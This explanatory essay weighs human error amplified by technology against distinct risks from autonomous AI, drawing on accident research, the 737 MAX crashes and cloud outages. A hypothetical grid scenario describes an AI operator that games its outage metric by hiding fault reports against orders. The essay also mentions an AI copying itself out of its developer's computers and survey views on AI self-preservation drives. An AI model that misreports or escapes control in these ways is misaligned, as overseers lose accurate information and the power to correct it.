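# Technological Catastrophe: Human Error Amplified by Tools, or a Distinct Risk from Autonomous Systems

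## The two positions and the terms they use

A technological catastrophe is harm on the scale of a society or larger that comes about through things people have built, such as power networks, weapons or software. Researchers disagree about where one would most likely begin. Some point to people, who make mistakes and sometimes mean harm, and whose tools now spread the effects widely. Others think that certain machines, above all advanced AI systems, add a danger that would remain even if every user were competent and well-meaning. To prevent a catastrophe, the first group would spend on training, checks and policing, while the second would want to test the machines, restrict them or not build them.

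### What each side claims

Amplification is the increase that a technology causes in the reach, speed or severity of a single act or error. The amplification view holds that this is all technology contributes to a catastrophe. Its defenders can accept that machines break, but they claim that anyone who traces a failure back far enough will find a person who mistyped, skipped a check, bought equipment that nobody understood, or wanted to do damage. For example, a clerk's slip that would spoil one page of a paper ledger can stop a country's payments when it is made in software the whole country relies on.

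People who attribute technological catastrophe to human error do so for opposite reasons. Some are alarmed by technology because of entrenchment, in which society comes to depend on a system so heavily that no one will accept the disruption of removing it, and every later mistake then passes through it. Others accept the value-neutrality thesis, which holds that artefacts have no moral value of their own and only their uses can be good or bad. The two groups agree that people are the source of catastrophe, but on little else. The first group wants society to rely less on the technology, whereas the second would rather correct or punish the user.

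The amplification view has had more defenders in newspapers than in journals. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) collected arguments against worrying about human extinction from AI from interviews, blog posts and opinion pieces, and restated three of them as premises and conclusions. One of the three, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty, is a version of the amplification view.

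Defenders of the distinct-risk view claim that an autonomous system would pose some danger even if nobody were careless or malicious. By autonomous, they mean that the system selects its own means to an objective and keeps pursuing the objective as circumstances change. They can grant that people design, buy and switch on every machine, and that careless people make everything worse, so their claim is narrower than critics sometimes suppose. The usual example, which Swoboda and colleagues repeat, is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. But an amplification theorist can attribute this outcome to human error, because Midas worded the wish badly and the magic did as he asked. The distinct-risk case needs an example of a user who asked with care and still got the wrong thing.

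A tool is an artefact whose user chooses both the goal and how to reach it. A hammer is a tool, and so is a program that copies a number into a thousand places on a person's instruction.

A person can believe that both dangers are real. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their control gradually weakens. The passive kind is close to what the critics of entrenchment fear. The two sides disagree about how much danger, if any, remains once human failings are excluded.

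There is no settled threshold for how large a harm must be to count as a catastrophe. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they propose to reserve "existential" for human extinction. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set the threshold for a catastrophe at about 10% of the world's population, with eventual recovery still possible. Not all of their examples meet it. One is a cyberattack that cripples a single nation's financial system, and very few nations hold a tenth of humanity. "On the scale of a society or larger" is a looser test that includes national disasters a 10% rule would exclude.

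### One power grid, three failures

A hypothetical regional power grid helps to distinguish the two positions. It serves a few million people, and its control software sends operating limits to every substation.

In version A, an engineer at the end of a shift leaves a digit out of a load limit. The software applies the limit everywhere within seconds, healthy lines shut off automatically, and the region loses power.

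In version B, a saboteur with a stolen password enters the same wrong limit on purpose. The software does exactly what it did in version A.

In version C, the company has handed daily operation to an AI system. Managers tell it to keep reported outages low and to pass on every fault report from the field. Reported outages fall fastest when fault reports never reach the log, so the system begins to suppress them, against its instructions. The figures look excellent, but repair crews stay at the depot, worn equipment accumulates across the network, and much of it fails at the same time during a hot week.

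None of these is yet a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie rightly class a regional power cut as a local harm. The blackout would have to last far longer, or disrupt water, fuel and hospitals across a whole country, to meet even the looser test. The case is useful for showing how harm starts, but not how it grows.

### Cause, responsibility and prevention

People who argue over such cases tend to shift between three questions: what caused the harm, who is responsible for it, and what change would prevent it. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others.

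Versions A and B show this most clearly. Once the wrong limit enters the software, the physical chain of events is the same in both. Responsibility differs greatly, since the engineer made a mistake and the saboteur committed a crime, but preventing the software from changing every substation at once would stop both failures. Someone who concludes that the software needs no attention because the saboteur is to blame has confused blame with prevention.

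In version C, the cause lies partly with the managers, who chose reported outages as their measure when they cared about actual outages, and partly in the route the system took to a good score. It is hard to say who is responsible for that route, because the managers did order the system to pass on the reports. Prevention is comparatively easy, since the company could count outages from customers' meters, which the AI system cannot edit, without first settling who was at fault.

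The literature often mixes the three questions together. Grey and Segerie sort risks by "causal responsibility to understand intervention points", a phrase that covers all three. The word "accident" causes similar confusion. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter read the post as saying that harm through negligence is not an accident. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that for a product the word sounds to him more like an accusation, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. Both used the word to settle who is to blame, which does little to explain why the aircraft crashed.

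*Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), by the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, gives the clearest treatment of the prevention question. They observe that each way of describing a risk implies a way the harm could have been avoided. People who speak of misuse imagine a malicious person with different motives or less access, while those who speak of an accident imagine a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. Both descriptions focus on the last step before the harm, though the causal chain is usually longer. Their example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a person in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators then found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. The engineers feared that an over-sensitive brake would make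 the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project. Better engineers might have helped, but so might a regulator who deterred them from disabling the brake.

### Four routes to harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third category, structural risk, alongside the usual two of misuse and accident. Later authors have separated misalignment from accidents, which makes four categories.

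Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with a technology. An accident is unintended harm caused by human error or a technical fault. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intended. Structural risk arises from the incentives and surroundings in which people act, so changing any one person's behaviour would leave the danger roughly unchanged. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than which event set it off. They also cite a contested reading of the First World War, in which interlocking railway timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On that reading, the railways helped to widen the war even though they worked as designed and nobody misused them.

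Authors draw the boundaries in different places, as four of the schemes show.

| Scheme | A person means harm | A fault or mistake | The system pursues the wrong thing | No single agent at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Accident | Structural risk |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Mistake | Misalignment | Structural risk |
| Grey and Segerie | Misuse | Accident, as an amplifier of other risks | Misalignment | Systemic risk |
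| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction (reliability) | Malfunction (loss of control) | Systemic risk |

The scheme with separate columns for mistakes and misalignment comes from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts risks by the kind of defence each one needs. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI system in misalignment, while a mistake has no adversary. In the paper's example of a mistake, an AI agent overloads a transmission line in a power grid because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Version C differs only in that the system had the fault reports and withheld them.

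Shah and colleagues define misalignment as harm that the AI system causes "knowingly" against the developer's intent, but they stretch the word to cover a bias picked up in training. The definition above, a mismatch between what the system pursues and what people intended, omits the word and so avoids a dispute over whether software can know anything. Version C counts as misalignment under both definitions.

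Version A fits less well. The control software behaved as its designers intended, so there was no accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, which requires unintended behaviour by a machine. Nor did any AI system make a mistake as Shah and colleagues define it. Authors classifying the risks of AI have understandably paid little attention to cases like the tired engineer. But this case is the best evidence for the amplification view, and the wider definition of an accident covers it by including human error.

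In the same DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from AI mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They argue that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely and should work as well on machines. They add that the record is good partly because "severe harm" is a very high bar. If they are right, version A almost never leads to catastrophe, and the amplification view has to rest on misuse. A critic of entrenchment can accept this record and still doubt that it will hold as dependence grows.

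Structural risk doesn't have its own version of the grid example because it can be an underlying cause in any of the others. The company may have dropped its second check on new limits, put off replacing passwords, or handed control to the AI system early because a rival had cut its prices. The four routes also overlap in other ways. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers, which involves both misuse and misalignment.

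In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) defend the view that misaligned AI with general, human-like ability poses catastrophic risks, and that well-aligned AI of the same ability creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse while reducing the risk from misalignment, though they do not consider this trade-off inevitable. In the grid example, an AI operator that faithfully carries out every order would have passed on the fault reports, but it would also have carried out the saboteur's order.

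### How experts divide

AI researchers are themselves split between the two positions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) About 10% replied, giving a sample of 111. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Three of the nine bear directly on this split.

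| Statement | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

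The answers fall into two clusters. People who expected AI to remain a tool also tended to think that it could be switched off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field calls this the "controllable tool" perspective. People with the "uncontrollable agent" perspective expect AI to develop self-preservation drives and believe technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. On average, the three professions barely differ on whether such drives will emerge, but they differ sharply on whether AI could be switched off. Perhaps the disagreement is less about what advanced systems will be like than about whether people could stop them.

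That reading needs caution because it rests on very few people. All nine averages for safety researchers are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were seven of them, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the fellowship at which Field ran the survey. Even if the 111 respondents were a random sample of the field, each percentage could be off by about nine points in either direction, so the 51% does not establish a majority. The sample was not random, since nine in ten of those who got the email did not answer, and people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

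The clusters are also looser than their names suggest. Field linked two statements when their correlation reached 0.25, the level at which one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared). The clusters group statements rather than respondents, so the survey doesn't measure how many experts hold either view. Correlations also don't establish what causes a belief. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% trusted the off switch, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come from not knowing the literature, but it is just as possible that people who already worry go and read it.

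The paper appeared in January 2025, so the percentages describe opinion before the following year's advances in AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, the programming jobs that AI agents could reliably finish went in that year from those that take a person under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. Field warns that breakthroughs can change expert opinion quickly.

A much larger survey seems to point the other way. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports that a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries one open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and found that existential threat was not their main concern. Both results can be true, because people tend to answer an open question with whatever is foremost in their minds. A researcher might name job losses and still agree, as 77%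 of Field's respondents did, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Surveys of this kind record what people believe but little about why. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) examines the reasons, using language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compares 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and classifies 82% of the pairs as real contradictions. These arose mostly from differences in forecasts and causal beliefs, and much less from differences in values. In one comparison, Yann LeCun, who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks controlling superhuman AI is impossible in the long run, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what present systems can do. They disagree about how fast more capable systems will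 arrive and whether people will get a second chance after a failure. Podcast guests are not a random sample either, and human coders checked the extraction for only thirty speakers.

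## What counts as human error

On the amplification view, someone's error or ill will is behind every technological catastrophe. How strong this claim is depends on whose errors count. An operator who presses the wrong button has clearly made an error. It is less clear whether the same is true of the designer who put two identical buttons side by side, or the manager who thought one operator was enough for a night shift. Much of the vocabulary for such cases comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester.

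### Reason's types of error

In 1990 James Reason defined an error as a planned series of mental or physical acts that fails to achieve its intended outcome for reasons other than chance. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, a course for health workers, uses this definition. Reason divided errors by the stage at which they arise. Slips and lapses happen when someone carries out a plan wrongly, and mistakes happen when the plan itself is wrong. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. The engineer in the power grid example could go wrong in any of these four ways.

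| Type | What goes wrong | The grid engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | An action differs from the one intended | Means to type 1,200 and types 120 |
| Lapse | Memory fails partway through a task | Forgets to restore a limit after maintenance |
| Mistake | The action goes as planned, but the plan is wrong | Works out the limit from the manual for another transformer |
| Violation | The person knowingly breaks a rule | Skips the required second check to get home |

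Errors and violations need different remedies. *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) describes errors as problems in handling information and violations as problems of motivation. If an engineer enters an unlikely number by mistake, a screen that queries it would catch the slip, but an engineer who skips checks because everyone else does would probably click past the query too.

The saboteur in version B of the example doesn't fit any of the four rows. Unlike an engineer who breaks a rule to save time, the saboteur wants a blackout. Reason's scheme describes people who are trying to run the system, so it covers accidents but not misuse.

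### Active failures and latent conditions

Reason also sorted failures by their distance from the accident. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots, nurses or control-room staff, and they take effect almost at once. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, managers and rule-writers leave in the system, and they can go unnoticed for years. In version A, the engineer's slip was the active failure, and the latent condition was software that let one entry change every substation without a check.

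Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compared a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures each have holes, which keep opening, closing and moving. Harm gets through only when holes in many slices line up for a moment. His example of an active failure is Chernobyl, where operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. But the test plan itself required them to switch off the emergency core cooling, as Reason (1990) had noted in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*.

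In his 1990 paper Reason wrote of latent "failures", but by the 2000 paper he preferred latent "conditions", explaining that the decisions behind them may be mistaken but need not be. For example, a manager who spends a limited budget sensibly still leaves something underfunded, which would be a failure under the older wording even though the manager may have done nothing wrong.

### Three Mile Island and normal accidents

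Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, doubted that better management could remove such weaknesses from every system. He built his theory on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979.

At about 4 a.m., workers were clearing a blockage in the equipment that purifies water for the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The pumps feeding the generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but somebody had left the valves in their pipes closed, probably after a test two days earlier, and a maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights. With nothing removing the heat, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling water, and a relief valve opened to lower it. Within seconds the reactor shut itself down, but its fuel kept giving off heat.

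The relief valve should have closed after about ten seconds, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. The light going out meant only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

Emergency pumps began to replace the lost water automatically. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they relied on the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into this tank, so its gauge rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned in training never to let the tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure, so they cut back the emergency pumps. More than a hundred alarms had gone off by then, which made it hard to pick out the few that mattered. The water fell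 below the top of the core. Someone eventually closed a second valve behind the stuck one, which ended the leak, but the operators did not restore enough cooling water in time. About half of the core melted, most of it after the leak had stopped.

Little radiation escaped and nobody died at the plant, so the accident was not a catastrophe. A presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it also criticised their training, their procedures and the layout of the control room. Perrow thought that even this blamed the operators too much. In his view, they had acted reasonably on what the instruments showed them, and their actions looked like errors only once investigators knew about the valve.

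In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow attributed such events to complex interactions and tight coupling. Interactions are complex when parts of a system can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expect. Coupling is tight when a failure in one part spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, a university is complex but loosely coupled, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argued that in a system like the nuclear plant, several small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw, however good the management. He called the result a normal accident because it is inevitable, even if it is rare.

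Perrow also did not think one organisation could handle both complex interactions and tight coupling, because the first requires people on the spot to be free to improvise and the second requires them to follow rehearsed steps strictly. Adding safety devices may not help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest, and Reason agreed that layered defences make a plant harder for its operators to understand. Perrow concluded that society should radically redesign some technologies and abandon others.

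Three Mile Island may not be the best example of Perrow's theory. At another plant in 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency water. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the company that made both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but no new instructions went out. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that the accident was not a normal one in Perrow's sense, because ordinary attention to the earlier incident could have prevented it.

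### The reply from high-reliability organisations

Researchers at Berkeley looked for organisations that ran dangerous technology without disaster, and studied air traffic control, a California power company with a nuclear plant, and two US Navy aircraft carriers. These organisations had several structures of authority and switched between them. On a quiet day, people defer to rank. When traffic builds up, they defer to whoever has the relevant skill, and in a clear emergency they take up rehearsed roles. Reason repeats one observation in which colleagues gather silently behind an overloaded air traffic controller, point at danger spots on the screen, and leave when the load eases. If organisations can change structure like this, Perrow's claim that none can both improvise and obey looks too strong.

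Perrow was not persuaded, because he had already classed air traffic control as less complex and less tightly coupled than a nuclear plant, so its good record did little to refute him. He also thought the Berkeley group had too little to say about power, since executives who profit from production rarely suffer in accidents. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of close calls with US nuclear weapons, gave him further support. Sagan had expected the high-reliability account to fit and found it often did not. He later described how backup safety devices can backfire, for instance when each person assumes somebody else is checking.

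The statistics also support Perrow. Suppose that three organisations each run a 5% risk of catastrophe every year, which no regulator would tolerate. The chance that all three get through five years without one is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so a clean record over a few years is weak evidence of safety. The Berkeley researchers preferred to count the occasions on which an organisation could have failed, such as a carrier's many thousands of landings. This gives much better evidence about landings, but it is less informative about accidents in which several unrelated faults have to coincide, because most landings involve no such combination.

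Neither side has shown that the other is wrong about the rarest accidents. Reason raised a more practical doubt about whether anyone can design a high-reliability organisation from the start, or whether it has to develop over many years of hazardous operation.

### Pilots and designers in the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines, mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS forced the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

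Early commentary often focused on the pilots. After the first crash, Boeing pointed to an existing checklist that would have stopped MCAS from moving the tail. A different crew had saved the same Lion Air aircraft that way the day before. At a May 2019 hearing, a senior member of Congress suggested that pilots trained in the United States would have coped.

Investigators then asked why two crews had failed. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It had assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and react within seconds. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had not reproduced the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off. During development, Boeing had also increased the distance MCAS could move the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much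 of the checking to Boeing's own employees. In 2020 a committee of the House of Representatives blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of openness and the regulator's weak oversight.

The pilots' actions still mattered. When Ethiopia published its final report in 2022, American and French investigators objected that it had neglected the crew's performance. But pilot error would have been an inadequate explanation on its own. Before the MAX could fly again, regulators demanded more training, but they also required Boeing to make MCAS compare both sensors and to limit how often it could act. With those design changes, a crew facing one bad sensor would be much less likely to need exceptional skill.

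### How 94% of crashes became the driver's fault

For years, US officials said that human error causes 94% of serious road crashes. The number comes from a survey by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Between July 2005 and December 2007, its researchers went to crash scenes before the police had cleared them, interviewed drivers and witnesses, and examined the road. The *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) covers 5,471 of these crashes.

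The researchers treated each crash as a simplified chain of events. They identified the event that made the collision unavoidable and normally chose one "critical reason" for it, often the last failure in the chain. In NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), the statistician Santokh Singh estimated that this reason lay with the driver in 94% of crashes, give or take 2.2 points. Vehicles accounted for about 2%, the environment for another 2%, and the rest were unknown.

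This method tends to assign the critical reason to the driver, because the driver is usually the last person able to prevent the crash. In one of NHTSA's examples, a pickup truck with almost no tread on its rear tyres lost its grip in heavy rain as the driver tried to overtake. NHTSA uses the case to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, yet the researchers gave the critical reason as driving too fast for the conditions. Either better tyres or a lower speed might have prevented the crash, but the survey allows only one reason per crash. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* explains more generally that the assumptions built into an accident model influence what investigators find with it. The researchers could look beyond the driver when the driver had no chance to react, as in another crash that they attributed to the road because leaves had completely covered a stop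 sign.

NHTSA acknowledged these limits. In the 2008 report it called the choice of a critical reason potentially subjective, and in both documents it warned readers not to treat the reason as the cause of the crash or as assigning fault. Singh added that researchers had not inspected vehicles in detail, so they mostly recorded faults visible from outside. Some readers ignored the warnings. One Maine resident attached NHTSA's sheet to testimony on a state bill, quoted the 94% and 2% figures, and said no data suggested that vehicle inspections make roads safer.

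In January 2022 Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, asked the Department of Transportation to stop using the 94 percent figure. According to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*, the department and state agencies had recast it as the share of crashes "due to human error", often while promoting automated vehicles. Homendy objected that this relieved everyone else, including the department, of responsibility for safety. NHTSA promised to change the wording on its website. In Streetsblog's interview *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), she said her own investigators also consider the vehicle, the road and the regulators.

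Other studies have produced similar numbers using different criteria, so the agreement between them means less than it appears to. Stanford CIS (2013) lists a British study from 1980 in which error or impairment was the "main" factor in 95% of crashes, and an American one from 2001 in which a driver's error "caused or contributed to" 99%.

The 94% figure is still useful for its original purpose. NHTSA wanted to know what happens just before a crash so that it could judge technology such as lane-departure warnings. But the survey could not show how many crashes would be avoided if a machine replaced the driver, because the machine might cause some of its own.

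### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes how designers who try to remove human error can create it elsewhere. They regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. Their own errors then cause problems, and the operator is left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate.

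One of those tasks is to take over when the automatic system fails. Manual skill fades without practice, so even an experienced operator may have lost it after years of watching a screen. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant, which manual operators used to build up by arriving a quarter or half an hour before their shift. Something is probably wrong with the plant when the operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than usual.

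The operator's other task is to monitor the system. Laboratory studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. If a computer makes decisions faster than people can, and with more information, an operator cannot check them as they happen. Bainbridge added that an automatic controller may hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training because their operators get so little practice.

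Two crashes in 2024 closely follow this pattern. Ford cars using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the system braked. The NTSB (2026) concluded that both drivers had relied too much on the automation, but also found that the driver-monitoring system was poor at detecting distraction. Its cameras could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. Ford also let drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise, and no federal standard prevented this. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that Homendy considers such systems a convenience that does not improve safety, because people often pay less attention when using them.

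Bainbridge reasoned from studies of skill and attention and did not compare accident rates, so her argument does not show that automation makes people less safe overall. An automatic system could prevent many errors, create a few new ones, and still make people safer. But her argument does give reason to doubt that the human contribution to accidents will disappear as machines take over more of the work.

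### The trouble with a wide or a narrow definition

The amplification view faces a dilemma about whose errors count as human error. Reason cites an analysis of 387 root causes behind 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984. Operators initiated about 8% of the causes. With maintenance, management, design and manufacturing added, people were responsible for at least 92%. Human error was therefore either a minor cause of these events or nearly the only one, depending on whose errors are included.

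If "human error" means only operators' mistakes, the claim that it causes technological disasters is informative, but often false or badly incomplete. It leaves out the misleading light at Three Mile Island, the single sensor behind MCAS, and most of what official inquiries found after the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open in 1987. The crew failed to close the doors, but they were overworked and short of staff, and managers were pressing them to keep to the timetable.

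If the term instead covers every designer, manager and regulator, the claim is nearly always true, but for an uninteresting reason. HPOG's *Managing Human Failures*, using text from Britain's workplace safety regulator, attributes almost all accidents at least partly to human failure. A writer in the trade magazine SHP remarks that this is hardly surprising when people design, build, operate and maintain every plant. It is hard to imagine an accident involving an artefact that would count against the claim. Even version C of the grid example, in which an AI system hides fault reports against its instructions, would count as human error, because somebody chose to install the system. Defenders of the distinct-risk view already grant that people design and switch on every machine, so they can accept that human error in this sense is always present.

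A person who could have prevented an accident has not necessarily made an error. A passer-by with a bucket of water, for example, could put out many fires that they did not start. Investigators often find that someone could have prevented an accident, and Reason counts this as evidence that human failures dominate even where a component broke. This common way of arguing makes the wide claim look stronger than it is.

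A middle course is to count an act as an error only if it departed from what the person intended or from what the task required, given what that person could have known. Ignoring the engineer's warning before Three Mile Island would count. Relying on one sensor for a system that can force an airliner's nose down very probably would too. A sensible decision with an unforeseeable side effect would not. The amplification view can be wrong under this definition, because a genuine normal accident would be a counterexample.

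The best defence of the wide sense is practical. It leads inquiries further up the organisation, to people with the budget and authority to act, whether or not those people deserve blame. Reason observed that nobody can predict the exact form of the next slip, but a safety team can find and correct a latent condition before anyone gets hurt. He compared active failures to mosquitoes, which keep coming however many one swats, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. A programme aimed only at operators would have addressed about 8% of the root causes in the nuclear figures.

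This defence works only if someone can recognise the weakness in advance. Reason admitted in 1990 that his idea would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only after an accident, and he called its terms "unacceptably vague". The cases here are fairly encouraging. The reactor maker's engineer had given a clear warning, and the House committee found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single sensor failure. But these two warnings were picked out in hindsight, so they do not show that safety teams can usually tell important warnings from the rest.

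The defence also concerns prevention and does not settle where the danger came from. Bainbridge wrote that a plant needs a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. People would make that decision, and they could be wrong to go ahead. Their responsibility for it would not show that the danger lay only in careless operation, because the reason not to build would be that even careful operators could not react in time.

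## How errors in entrenched technology could bring down a civilisation

An accident can kill hundreds of people, or leave a region without power for a night, and still pose no threat to the society around it. Critics of entrenchment fear that this will stop being true once a society relies on a few systems for almost everything. They fear collapse, in which a society lastingly loses the ability to feed, govern and protect its people. Their argument needs five premises:

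1. People will always make errors, including errors of design.
2. Technology increases how far and how fast an error spreads.
3. As people come to depend on a technology, they lose the means of doing without it.
4. Systems that share a component tend to fail at the same time.
5. Repairing a failed system often requires other systems that have failed with it.

If all five are true, an error will sooner or later disable many essential systems together, nobody will have a substitute, and repairs will be slow. This may or may not amount to a collapse.

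### Errors continue, and software spreads them

On 28 February 2017, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, was investigating a slow billing system. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, the engineer followed an established procedure to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed more than intended. Many websites stopped working for several hours. AWS then changed the tool so that nobody could remove so many servers so quickly.

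Fixing one tool doesn't prevent errors in the next. *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (Financial Express, 2026) cites a tracker that lists 62 major outages at four cloud companies since January 2020. Eighteen of them happened between January and 10 November 2026, compared with about seven a year over the previous six years. The industry has grown, so the increase doesn't prove that engineers have become more careless. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the year's major incidents mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems, and not to cyberattacks.

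Repairs also cause errors. AI tools now find security flaws much faster than people did. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reports that Microsoft fixed about 1,400 flaws in one monthly update in autumn 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Each fix changes the code and can have unexpected effects. In six days that November, outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator, a large bank and several other organisations, and in most cases a system upgrade had gone wrong.

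People will almost certainly go on making errors, but the danger depends on how many get past the defences and how far their effects spread. Pilots and mechanics still make mistakes, yet flying is far safer than it was fifty years ago because aircraft and procedures catch more of them.

The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 shows how far an error can spread. CrowdStrike sells security software for companies' Windows computers and sends it new instructions over the internet to keep up with attackers. In February its engineers had introduced a type of instruction with 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed for five months because the tests and early instructions all allowed any value in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing one.

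The July update required the software to look for a 21st value. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the software read past the end of its list and the computer crashed. A separate program for catching bad instructions missed the error because it also assumed that there would be 21 values. CrowdStrike had not tried the update on a small group of computers first, so the mistake reached customers around the world almost at once. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services.

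Even if a network spreads corrections as quickly as errors, they may not repair the computers already affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it, but those that had crashed could not simply download the correction. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* describes a workaround that staff had to apply by hand to each computer, unless their organisation could automate it.

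Nuclear weapons can magnify an error far more than software can. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though without the president. In June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip caused NORAD's system to report incoming missiles again, and bomber crews started their engines. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches.

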